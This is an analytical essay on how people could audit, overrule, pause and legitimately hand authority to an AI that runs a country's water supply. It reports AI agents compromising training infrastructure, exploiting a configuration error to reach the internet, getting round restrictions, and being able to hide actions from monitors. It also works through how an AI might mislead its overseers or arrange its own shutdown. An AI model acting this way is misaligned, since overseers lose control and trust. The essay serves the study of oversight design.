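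A captured member may also pass every test. If whoever controls her cares only about the canal in one valley, she can review the other plans conscientiously and collect her bonuses. Planted faults are therefore much better for detecting idle overseers than corrupt ones.

### Random re-checks

A long chain of checkers adds little work if each level re-checks only a small random sample of the level before. Suppose the AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and inspectors examine 500 of them. A second team repeats 5 per cent of the inspectors' work, which is 25 cases, and a third repeats 5 per cent of that, which is about one. The total is 526 cases. Even an endless chain would never exceed 527, because each level adds only a twentieth as many cases as the one before. The members of the assembly could read the one remaining case themselves, in public. In theory the regress would continue, but the rest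 of it would be small enough to ignore.

The re-checks must also deter the people whose work they cover. An inspector who gains 10 by hiding a fault, and has a 5 per cent chance of a re-check, will be honest only if the penalty for getting caught exceeds 200. A penalty 20 times the gain is feasible when the gain is a free holiday, but if the gain is 1 million, the penalty must exceed 20 million, which is more than most inspectors own. Checking more of the important cases lowers the required penalty, but somebody has to decide which cases are important, and that person could leave out an important one.

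Sampling is also more likely to detect repeated misconduct than a single bad decision. A 5 per cent sample will soon include a lie by an inspector who lies regularly, but it has a 95 per cent chance of missing a single ruinous decision among the 10,000. The council would therefore have to examine all the largest decisions, and could leave the closing of individual sluices to the sample.

As in Gujarat, the second reading must also come from instruments that the overseen party does not control.

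### How KPMG got hold of the inspection list

Checking a sample of cases deters bad work only if the people being checked don't know in advance which cases will be chosen. In the United States, auditors check companies' accounts, and a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, checks the auditors. Congress created the board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Each year its inspectors re-examine some of the large firms' audits, and the firms are not supposed to know which ones until shortly beforehand.

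KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had done badly in these inspections. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the regulator's inspections of KPMG. He brought confidential documents with him, including a list of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Cynthia Holder, a former colleague of his, also moved to KPMG. Jeffrey Wada, an inspector who still worked for the regulator and wanted a job at the firm, then leaked the lists for the next two years. Senior partners used the information to have staff recheck the chosen audits before the inspectors arrived.

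The scheme ended in early 2017, when a KPMG partner reported it and the firm told the regulators. KPMG dismissed several senior people. Federal prosecutors charged six people in 2018, and the following year the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined KPMG $50 million, partly because staff had also cheated on training exams.

The SEC oversees the audit regulator and itself answers to Congress, but none of these bodies uncovered the leak. An insider did, and if that partner had been slightly more loyal to the firm, KPMG might have kept the lists for years. KPMG also did not need to win over the regulator's leaders, because a list is small enough for one inspector who wanted a job to supply it. We know only about the theft that came to light, so we cannot tell from this case how often such thefts succeed.

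The timing of the draw is easy to improve. If auditors hand over a sealed copy of every file before the regulator picks its sample, learning the sample in advance won't help them, because they can no longer change the files. The council could ask the AI to send the records of all 10,000 decisions to an outside archive each night, then draw the sample with numbered balls the next morning, so there would be no list to steal beforehand. But the AI would still write the records and could falsify all of them before sending them, so the council would need its own gauges to catch that.

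### Nine votes

Since no method makes any single overseer safe, the model arrangement also relies on having several. Suppose five of the nine council members must approve a plan, and a captor wins over each member with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. The probability that the captor wins over a particular five members and not the other four is 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.00066 per cent. There are 126 ways to pick five members out of nine, so the probability of exactly five captured members is about 0.083 per cent. Adding the cases with six to nine brings the probability of a captured majority to about 0.09 per cent, or one council in 1,100.

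If each member's probability of capture rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the probability of a captured majority becomes about 110 times as high, at about 9.9 per cent. Checks on individual members, such as bans on later jobs, therefore help a great deal even if they only lower each member's probability from 0.3 to 0.2.

These figures assume that each member is captured independently of the others. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that a single cause captures all nine at once, such as a threat to all their families or an AI that controls everything they read, the probability of a captured majority rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0009, or about 5.1 per cent. The shared cause accounts for about 98 per cent of that risk. Making every member immune to individual capture would lower the total only to 5 per cent, and so would adding 100 more members. Halving the chance of the shared cause would nearly halve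 the total.

The 5 per cent is invented, and a real council would find the true figure very hard to estimate. Shared causes of failure are rare, and when one occurs, the people who would have reported it fail too. But the council can list ways its nine members could fail together. They may owe their posts to the same nominator, use the same AI assistant, have the same professional training or live in the same city.

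Splitting the council helps if it separates these causes. Suppose courts, regional governments and the assembly each appoint three members, and each group of three has its own 5 per cent chance of being captured as a block. With the individual risk at 0.1, the probability of a captured majority is then about 2.3 per cent instead of 5.1. Capturing one block is no longer enough, because the captor also needs at least two of the other six members. This gain disappears if all three groups depend on the AI for their information, because they would then share a cause of capture despite their separate appointments.

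Letting a small number of members halt the AI makes a halt harder for captors to prevent but easier for them to cause. If any three members can halt it, captors need at least seven seats to prevent a halt but only three to cause one. If each member has an independent 0.3 probability of being captured, as the table assumes, captors hold at least seven seats about 0.4 per cent of the time and at least three about 54 per cent of the time.

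| Votes needed to halt the AI | Captors can prevent a halt | Captors can cause a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 96% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 54% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 27% |
| 5 | 9.9% | 9.9% |

The right-hand column matters only if some captor wants to halt the AI. The company that built it would rarely want to, but a rival company, a hostile government or a politician who could gain from a failed harvest might. A needless halt during the drought could stop the pumps that supply the capital.

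The best rule depends on how much worse a blocked halt is than a needless one. The figures here assume that captors use whatever power they have. Requiring four votes for a halt instead of five lowers the chance of a blocked halt by 7.4 percentage points and raises the chance of a needless one by 17.2, so it is worthwhile if a blocked halt is more than 2.3 times as harmful. Going from four votes to three is worthwhile only if a blocked halt is more than about 13 times as harmful. If the AI needs to be halted in only one year out of ten, a blocked halt matters only in that year, and these thresholds rise to 23 and 127.

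A person who thinks a rogue AI could kill everyone will consider 127 low and choose three votes, or even one. Someone who expects the AI's faults to resemble those of an ordinary bad government will want five, even if the two agree about how corruptible council members are. Less corruptible members make the choice easier. If each member has a 0.1 probability of being captured and three votes are enough, captors can cause a halt only 5.3 per cent of the time.

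No voting rule helps if the same threat or the same false readings sway all nine members, because captors can then prevent a halt even when a single vote would be enough to order one.

### The White House accord and its four layers

The United States is building a chain of checks on its AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses it, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes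 sure the company fixes the problems.

The National Law Review points out that these layers are familiar from banking and public accounting, and the companies had already adopted several of them. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, adds that existing safeguards do not always hold. The OpenAI model behind the break-in at Hugging Face had got round an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web. This supports having the other layers, as long as they do not fail for the same reason.

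On 3 December members of the US administration's AI task force met the companies that had signed the AI accord and agreed on dates. According to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies promised to set up internal safety teams and bring in outside auditors before the end of the year.

| Layer | Date in the White House statement | What remains open |
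|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Process announced by 31 December 2026, minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards will be |
| Internal team | 31 December 2026 | Whom the team can overrule |
| External auditor | 31 December 2026 | Who counts as independent, and whether anyone publishes the results |
| Board committee | Companies "will aim" for a first review by 31 January 2027 | What directors must do about a bad finding |

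On these dates, a company will have an auditor up to a month before it has the minimum standards the auditor is supposed to check. That may be harmless if the auditor spends January learning how the company works, but it would be worse if the auditor helped write the standards and then judged the company's compliance with them. The minimum standards also cover the companies' controls, not the auditors. According to TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian report on the same statement, the companies stressed that the industry needs standards for auditing these controls and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

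Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a commentary for Fortune, calls the lack of rules for auditors a critical gap. She describes a firm that helps design a company's controls, evaluates them within a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for approval of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of assessors' work. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so such rules would bring it business and keep out unaccredited competitors, but her description of the gap is right. The National Law Review finds the same omissions, and adds that the signatories did not agree to publish audit reports or give the government a say in choosing the auditors.

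The accord's chain of checkers runs from the model to the controls, the team, the auditor, the directors and finally the shareholders, who elect the directors. Shareholders bear gains and losses, as Alchian and Demsetz say the final checker should, but mostly the company's own. They profit from an early release and bear little of the harm it does to other people. The company also pays everyone in these layers, so they could all fail for the same reason. Before the reform, Gujarat's auditors were likewise paid by the firms they audited.

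### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a government body outside this chain. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. Clayton chaired the SEC when it fined KPMG, so he has dealt with a failure in the oversight of auditors before.

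The Force's first action followed an incident at Anthropic. According to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), a model that the company was testing had submitted visa applications. The Force told AI companies to report such incidents, and it began work in mid-October on a 120-day clock (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If the clock started when the Force adopted its charter, it runs out in mid-February, about two weeks after the companies' last deadline.

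Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, told CNBC that the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their work. According to MeriTalk's summary of the interview, he suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify and enforce compliance. This would be a real second check if officials had their own technical staff and could inspect companies without notice. But the accord gives no agency the job of supervising compliance and sets no penalties, so Kupor pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility, which mostly apply after a product has hurt somebody.

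The Force's independence is also limited. It belongs to the administration of a president who opposes new AI rules and has said that companies should police themselves. He cannot run for a third term, so voters can respond only when they elect Congress or choose his successor. Voters are still the final check, but they will have to judge the Force's audit work even though nobody is required to publish the audits.

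### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would check the auditors. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says, without independent confirmation, that the body would certify outside auditors and set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents.

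Certification could fill the gap that Desai describes faster than Congress is likely to. The companies know the technology, and each has some reason to hold the others to a common standard, since an accident at one could lead to regulation of them all. But the Authority would be certifying the auditors who check the companies that founded it. They all have an interest in an undemanding standard, so the checks could easily become lax. If every auditor learned from the same manual, they would also all miss the problems it overlooked.

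The companies used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers, as their model. FINRA is also a private body, but the law requires brokers who deal with the public to join it, and it can fine or expel them. The SEC oversees FINRA, whose rules need SEC approval. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but Stan reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

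Without such a law, the Authority would resemble FINRA but lack the powers that make brokers obey FINRA. A broker whom FINRA expels can't easily go on selling shares to the public. Nobody has yet set out what the Authority could do to a company that ignored it, and a company that disliked its verdict on an auditor could leave the Authority and keep the auditor.

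## Overruling the AI and taking back its authority

After an audit, somebody has to act on the report. In the model arrangement, this may mean overruling an AI that runs the water supply and the budget and is often right when its overseers are wrong.

### Four powers

"Stopping the AI" may mean any of four powers, and no single body should hold all of them.

| Power | Who should hold it | How fast it must work | What makes it hollow |
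|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoing one decision | The council | Before the decision takes effect | The council learns too late, or the AI brings back almost the same plan |
| Pausing the system | The council | Minutes or hours | Nobody else can run the pumps |
| Changing the mandate | The assembly | Weeks or months | The AI interprets the new wording |
| Ending its authority | The assembly, confirmed by a referendum | Months, in stages | Nobody remembers how to govern without it |

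If the council vetoes a plan to cut the valley's water by 40 per cent, the AI could return the next day with a plan to cut it by 39, so the council needs a rule that a vetoed plan cannot come back without the changes it asked for. If the council can lift a pause on the AI by itself, people who want the AI back will put pressure on its nine members, so it should at least have to publish its reasons for lifting the pause. Requiring more votes for a halt would make needless halts less likely, but it would also make necessary ones easier to block.

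The model arrangement does not specify who can end the AI's authority. The council should not have this power, because it could then threaten to bring down the government whenever it lost an argument. The assembly is a better choice, but 150 people picked by lottery should probably not abolish a country's system of government without a referendum. That would take months, and the council could keep the AI paused in the meantime if the country can cope without it for that long.

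### Why an AI might resist correction

All four powers depend on the AI being corrigible, unless people can enforce them against its will. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) say that such an AI must let people correct it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and make sure that any new systems it builds are corrigible too.

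An AI can have a reason to resist being turned off even if it does not fear death. If its goal is to deliver water to the capital, it will deliver less once someone turns it off, and it would also make less progress on almost any other goal. Soares and colleagues study the simplest correction, a button that shuts the AI down, and show how hard it is to give an AI a goal that makes it obey the button and not interfere with its use.

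Suppose the AI scores 100 if it finishes its work and 20 if it shuts down on request, and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the shutdown button. Its expected score is 60. If misleading the council would lower that chance to 10 per cent but reduce the score for finished work to 90, its expected score would be 83, so it has a reason to mislead the council. Its designers might respond by raising the score for shutting down to 150. The AI's expected score is then 125 if it behaves normally, but 144 if it raises the chance of a press to 90 per cent and again reduces the score for finished work to 90. It could raise that chance by causing harm on purpose until somebody pressed the button.

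The designers could instead make the AI value being shut down exactly as much as it would have expected to value carrying on. It would then have no reason to give up any of its work to influence whether someone presses the button. But Soares and colleagues prove that such an AI also would not accept the slightest inconvenience to keep the button working. If it were writing the software for a thousand pumps and could save a minute by leaving out the stop command, it would leave the command out.

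An AI that values being shut down at whatever it expects to score if nobody presses the shutdown button can gain by arranging its own shutdown. In one example, the AI scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, when the AI scores 10, so the AI values a shutdown at 10 too and expects 10 however the coin lands. An AI managing the drought might likewise prefer to have itself shut down in every dry year.

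Designers could add a penalty for deception, but the AI would then have a reason to find ways of misleading people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Even an obedient AI would need a definition of shutting down. If it is halfway through building a dam, stopping every machine at once might endanger people nearby, while making the site safe might require parts of the AI to keep running for days.

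*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) suggests making the AI unsure of its own estimate of what is good. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or minus 10. If the AI acts alone, the expected value is 0. If it defers to a person who always judges correctly, the expected value is 5, because that person blocks the bad plan. The AI therefore has a reason to keep the off switch.

This protects the council less than it seems to. If the AI is 90 per cent sure that its plan is good, it expects a value of 8 from acting alone. Deferring to a perfect judge would be worth 9, but deferring to a council that is right 70 per cent of the time would be worth only 6, so the AI does better by bypassing the council. A country hands its affairs to an AI because the AI judges better than people do, but this reason to defer fails when that is true. *Human Control* (2023) notes that the proof for a related scheme,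 in which the AI has to infer what a human values, assumes that the human gives the best possible instructions. Making the AI less sure of itself would help, but according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), too much uncertainty makes it perform badly.

*Human Control* also describes a better version of the balanced score, which gives the AI a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building systems that ignore it. But it concludes that nobody has found an algorithm that makes a system accept correction across a range of plausible toy examples. Nayebi (2026) still works from the conditions that Soares and colleagues set out eleven years earlier.

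### What developers claim about their models

These proofs are about an idealised agent that maximises a fixed score. Today's models learn their behaviour from text and feedback, and may be easier or harder to correct than that agent, so developers have to test them.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls Astra the company's most aligned model to date. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks, with the surrounding security systems as a tempting shortcut. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went for the shortcut in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal to allow an action. These results are good, but OpenAI designed and graded the tests itself. The tests also show whether a model stays within its limits during a task, not whether it would give up authority over something it had been running for years.

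The behaviour can also change from one model to the next. In July OpenAI described a long-running model that often kept trying when it hit a restriction, whereas earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user. Anthropic asks Claude in its constitution not to undermine legitimate human oversight, though Claude may object openly or decline to take part. This is what the company wants from the model, and only tests can show how far training has achieved it.

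### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The best recent evidence that a developer can stop parts of its work is that OpenAI did so several times between July and September 2026. On 20 July it shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The longer pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

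| When (2026) | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| From 20 July | The container service for training, though some work later resumed under tighter rules |
| Two weeks, before 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run |
| 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models |

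OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days, which puts the start on 20 September, about five days before the public heard of it. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to have to pause again.

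OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions that the pauses brought great cost and delays to its research. Nobody forced the company to pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the government voluntarily when it slowed work on Astra in August. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

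But they are a weak test of whether a country could halt an AI that governs it, because little outside the company depended on what OpenAI stopped. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on products for customers continued during the summer pause, so people could still use ChatGPT. Switching off ChatGPT for two weeks would have been a harder test, though still mild compared with switching off the water supply.

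OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to start again. Before training resumed on 1 October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the nonprofits it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but three weeks after the restart they had not verified the fixes.

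The council could copy a rule OpenAI introduced that summer. When monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to continue. In the drought, if nobody could explain a gauge reading within a set time, changes to that region's canals would stop automatically.

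Such a rule depends on monitoring, because a fault that no monitor notices would not lead to a pause. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it watches. It also aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern, so a pause might take an hour. An AI making 10,000 decisions a day would make about 400 more in that time. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports an argument that detecting misbehaviour early is an essential part of corrigibility, because otherwise the harm may come before anyone uses the off switch.

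### When a halt does more harm than the fault

An AI that would obey an order to shut down can still become impossible to halt in practice, because halting it would do more damage than leaving it running. Suppose an AI runs the water supply, and a fault in it would do 100 units of damage if nobody stopped it. In the first year a halt would do only 5 units of damage, because the engineers who used to run the supply still work there, so the council should halt the AI once it puts the chance of a fault above 5 per cent. Ten years later the engineers have left and a halt would do 60 units of damage, so the council should wait until it is 60 per cent sure. If a halt would do more than 100 units of damage, the council should let the AI carry on even when it is certain of the fault.

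A country could reach this point without choosing to. Closing a manual control room that nobody has used for three years saves money, and so does leaving the jobs of retiring staff unfilled. A well-meaning AI would recommend these savings because each makes sense on its own, and an AI trying to avoid being halted would recommend the same ones. The council could not tell from the recommendations which kind of AI it had.

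Keeping the old equipment makes it much easier to take back control from an AI. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine by taking over the grid's control computers. Staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. They could do this because the manual switches still existed and they knew how to use them. Full reservoirs and hospital generators also help, since a halt that causes no harm on the first day may become unbearable in the third week.

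Keeping people able to work without the AI is harder than keeping backup equipment. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent a few months afterwards. The study was not randomised, so part of the drop may have another cause. But these doctors still did some procedures without AI, whereas water engineers in the model arrangement might not make an unaided decision for years.

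Institutions can recover a lost skill if they notice the loss in time. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars and later resumed, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. It still had manuals and older officers who remembered how. Forty years after an AI took over a country's water, almost everyone who had run the system without it would have retired. The council would also have fewer people to advise it, because hydrologists mostly learn to spot a bad plan by making plans of their own.

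### The Last Judge

People could insist on a final check before granting an AI authority that may be hard to take back. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a superintelligent AI that works out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, then acts where those wishes agree. Before the programmers set it irrevocably in motion, a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, could approve or reject the predicted outcome. Yudkowsky was unsure whether a safe design would need such a judge.

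The case for a single yes or no is that it is hard to abuse, because someone who can only refuse leaves humanity no worse off than before. Someone who could adjust the outcome would in effect rule the world. Yudkowsky writes that "steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He would allow the programmers perhaps three attempts at a design, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). Someone who could look through sixteen designs would have four bits, enough to pick a personal favourite.

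If the council, too, can veto drought plans without limit, it can keep rejecting them until it gets one it likes, and so set water policy, which is the assembly's job. A reasonable rule would be to send the question to the assembly after a third veto on the same subject.

Yudkowsky also gives an argument against the Last Judge, that the past may have no right to veto the future. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including by interracial marriage, and some might have used a veto to prevent it. He expects any good future to contain something that would shock us, so a judge could reject a good future because it was shocking.

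*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that nobody should rely on such a veto for safety. The veto might fail. Reckless builders who were sure of their design might remove it. Careful builders might disable it if it kept refusing, because they suspected a fault and feared that a rival was about to launch something worse. In the version the post examines, the AI consults an idealised copy of the judge, and an error in the idealising could lead the copy to approve what the real person would have refused. The post still sees some value in the veto and compares it to a seat belt, which is useful unless the driver believes that it protects against everything.

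I think the more serious weakness for a world-managing AI is that the judge gets only one chance to say no. The judge would probably learn about the outcome from the AI's own forecast, and could not reject it over a fault that appeared 20 years later. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a last decision, after which the programmers have no further special role. His later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reserves the whole proposal for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals. People with less confidence would need more than one chance to say no.

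### Authority that lapses unless someone renews it

One way to make people regularly reconsider the AI's authority is to let it expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it. If nobody can agree, the AI loses power. Governments have long used such rules for emergency powers, which, like an AI's authority, are broad and often seem too useful to give up.

In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year under a 1976 law unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. The person who uses the powers also decides whether to keep them, so the expiry date does little to limit them. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as Trump did in 2019 after both houses voted to end his emergency at the Mexican border.

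In France, parliament must approve any extension of a state of emergency beyond 12 days. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, parliament extended the emergency six times, for nearly two years in all. It then wrote versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law, so these continued after the emergency expired.

South Africa's constitution is stricter. A state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last up to three months, and every one after the first needs the votes of 60 per cent of the Assembly's members. During the COVID-19 pandemic the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under another law, which let a minister extend it by a month at a time. It lasted just over two years.

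For the AI, this suggests that the assembly should decide on renewal without a recommendation from the AI, and that the rule should cover every route by which the AI could hold power. Otherwise ministers could let its mandate lapse and then sign whatever it advised. Renewal should also get harder with time, because people get used to approving it. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that extending a state of emergency should take a simple majority of the legislature at first, then 60, 70 and finally 80 per cent. In the assembly of 150, those thresholds would be 76, 90, 105 and 120 votes.

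At the last step, however, 31 members could end the AI's authority against the wishes of the other 119, perhaps in the middle of a drought. If the pumps would stop when that authority lapsed, the assembly would renew it every time, whatever it thought of the AI, and a few stubborn members could win almost any concession by withholding their votes. An expiry date is therefore credible only if the consequences of letting the authority lapse are tolerable.

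Delegating authority to the AI in stages makes it easier to manage a lapse in that authority. The AI might first draft water plans for officials to sign, then run one region by itself, and only later the whole country. If the assembly did not renew its authority, the AI would drop back one stage instead of losing all of it. Its authority over water, hospitals and taxes could also expire in different months, so that the country never had to replace all of it at once. But officials who went back to signing the plans would need to understand them, so the country would have to keep training and employing people it seldom needed.

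Rehearsed shutdowns keep those people in practice and show what harm a halt would do. Netflix's program Chaos Monkey switches off the company's servers at random during working hours, so its engineers have to build services that survive the loss. A country could run its water supply without the AI for one week in every quarter. If the AI does the job 10 per cent better than people can, that would lose less than 1 per cent of the year's performance. Rehearsals should sometimes come without warning, since an AI given the date in advance could fill the reservoirs and make the halt look easier than it is.

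A rehearsal gives much less evidence about whether the AI would accept losing its authority for good. An AI that expects to resume work after a week gives up very little by shutting down, so even one that would resist a permanent shutdown has good reason to cooperate.

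## Whether such an arrangement could be legitimate

Even if the assembly has to renew the AI's authority every few years, the farmers in the valley can ask why they should obey it in the meantime. Police enforcement may explain why they do obey, and good water management may give them a reason to be glad of the AI, but a right to rule goes beyond both. If a government has that right, people have some duty to comply with its decisions even when they would have decided differently. Philosophers disagree about where the right comes from, and their theories have different implications for an AI under human oversight.

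### Knowing better and being in charge

Robert Dahl sets out the case for rule by guardians in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) before arguing against it. The case is that ruling well takes knowledge of what is good for people, knowledge of how to bring it about, and the will to do it. A few people have, or could acquire, far more of these than everybody else, so those few should rule.

Dahl replies that no group has ever shown that it has all three qualities. He also thinks political decisions are rarely just technical. Hydrologists can estimate how much a higher dam would reduce flood risk, but they have no special skill at deciding how much tax people should pay for the extra safety. A patient who follows a doctor's advice can still change doctors, but people who submit to guardians give up that choice.

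Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that a superintelligent AI might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human could have. If Rost is right, the case against guardians has to rest on Dahl's other objections. The objection about technical skill becomes weaker, because an AI that had talked to every citizen might predict better than a parliament how they would weigh safety against tax, though citizens would still not be making the choice themselves. The objection about the patient still fully applies if nobody can take back the AI's authority.

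In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at finding them. He denies that this entitles those people to give orders, and calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A neighbour who is a brilliant accountant has no right to run your finances. An argument for rule by experts needs a further premise, that people who know better may command those who know less, and Estlund thinks this premise must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Somebody can always reasonably object to a particular group of experts, for instance because educated people may share a bias that nobody has identified. The same objection applies to an AI, since its training may have distorted its values in ways its makers have not found.

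Estlund's own theory leaves one way for an AI to have authority over people who haven't agreed to it. In his example, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. The passenger never agreed to obey her, but Estlund argues that refusing would be wrong, and that a wrongful refusal doesn't free him from her authority. If refusing an AI's rule were as plainly wrong, refusing might not free people from its authority either. But the flight attendant's authority covers only the rescue and ends with it, and the passenger can see for himself that people need help.

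### Results, reasons and control

An AI is more likely to count as legitimate under Joseph Raz's account of authority. *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) argues that an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by relying on their own judgement. A farmer already has reason not to exhaust the groundwater she shares with her neighbours. She cannot see how much they pump, so she will probably act on that reason better if she follows the AI's quota, and she need not understand how the AI calculated it. This kind of authority varies by person and subject, so the quota may bind the farmer but not a hydrologist who knows the valley better than the AI does. Raz also excludes matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry.

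Somebody still has to check that people do better by following the AI. Rost sees two obstacles. The AI may change the country so much that nobody can say what would have happened without it, and it may be able to shape the figures by which people judge it. Even accurate figures would reveal little about rare disasters. Suppose the risk of a great disaster is 2 per cent a year under human governments and 1 per cent under the AI. The probability of twenty years without a disaster would then be 67 per cent under humans and 82 per cent under the AI. A citizen who began with even odds that the AI was the safer ruler should be only 55 per cent confident of it after twenty years of AI rule without a disaster. She could judge its handling of water leaks within a year, because they happen every day. Raz's theory therefore supports an AI's authority best in fields with frequent and measurable results,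 and least in preventing catastrophes, where the AI's supporters most want to use it.

John Rawls argues in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably accept. He says officials must justify their decisions on basic questions with reasons all citizens can share, such as fairness, and not with the doctrine of one religion. An AI might fail this requirement because its reasoning is opaque, meaning that nobody has the tools to read it yet, or incomprehensible, meaning that no human could follow it even with full access. Engineers might fix opacity. Rost thinks only incomprehensibility would permanently undermine legitimacy, and expects it in a system whose advantage comes from thinking in ways people cannot.

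That may be too pessimistic about ordinary decisions. Rawls lets officials rely on uncontroversial science, and few citizens could check a vaccine trial for themselves. In the drought, the valley's residents could judge whether it is fair for regions to lose water in proportion to their reserves, even if they couldn't follow the AI's rainfall forecast. Still, other people have checked the vaccine trial, while perhaps nobody could check the forecast. The AI could also persuade residents with a simple reason that had nothing to do with its actual decision.

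Philip Pettit's theory makes the AI's good character irrelevant. In *Republicanism* (1997) he describes a slave whose master is so kind that he never interferes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave could not stop him. Pettit calls this domination. Even an excellent AI would dominate the valley unless people could stop it if it changed. The veto, the dismissal of the council and the expiry of the mandate are the right kind of safeguards, provided they work in practice. The council needs restraining too, because its nine members would dominate the valley if they could misuse an obedient AI.

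Thomas Simpson objected in 2017 that this standard is impossible to meet, since any large enough group of neighbours could band together and dominate you. Most people would also say that it matters how likely a master is to turn cruel. Pettit can answer that a group nobody has organised isn't yet a master, but that answer doesn't apply to a governing AI, which already exists as an agent and runs public affairs.

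Hélène Landemore defends democracy on the ground that many people together can make better decisions than a few. Her book *Democratic Reason* (2013) draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a varied group of problem-solvers can beat a group of the best individual ones, because the best tend to get stuck in the same places. But the theorem assumes that no single solver always finds the best answer, and an AI that almost never got stuck would come close to violating this assumption. The argument still supports an assembly on questions where ordinary people have information the AI lacks, such as what losing a farm would do to a family. Where people and the AI both know something useful, it favours a group that includes both over either alone.

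### The argument that refusing costs lives

The strongest case for a handover is about deaths. Its steps are:

- An AI with final authority would prevent many deaths that would otherwise happen.
- People could know this before they handed authority over.
- Keeping final authority in human hands is not worth those deaths.
- So it would be wrong to refuse.

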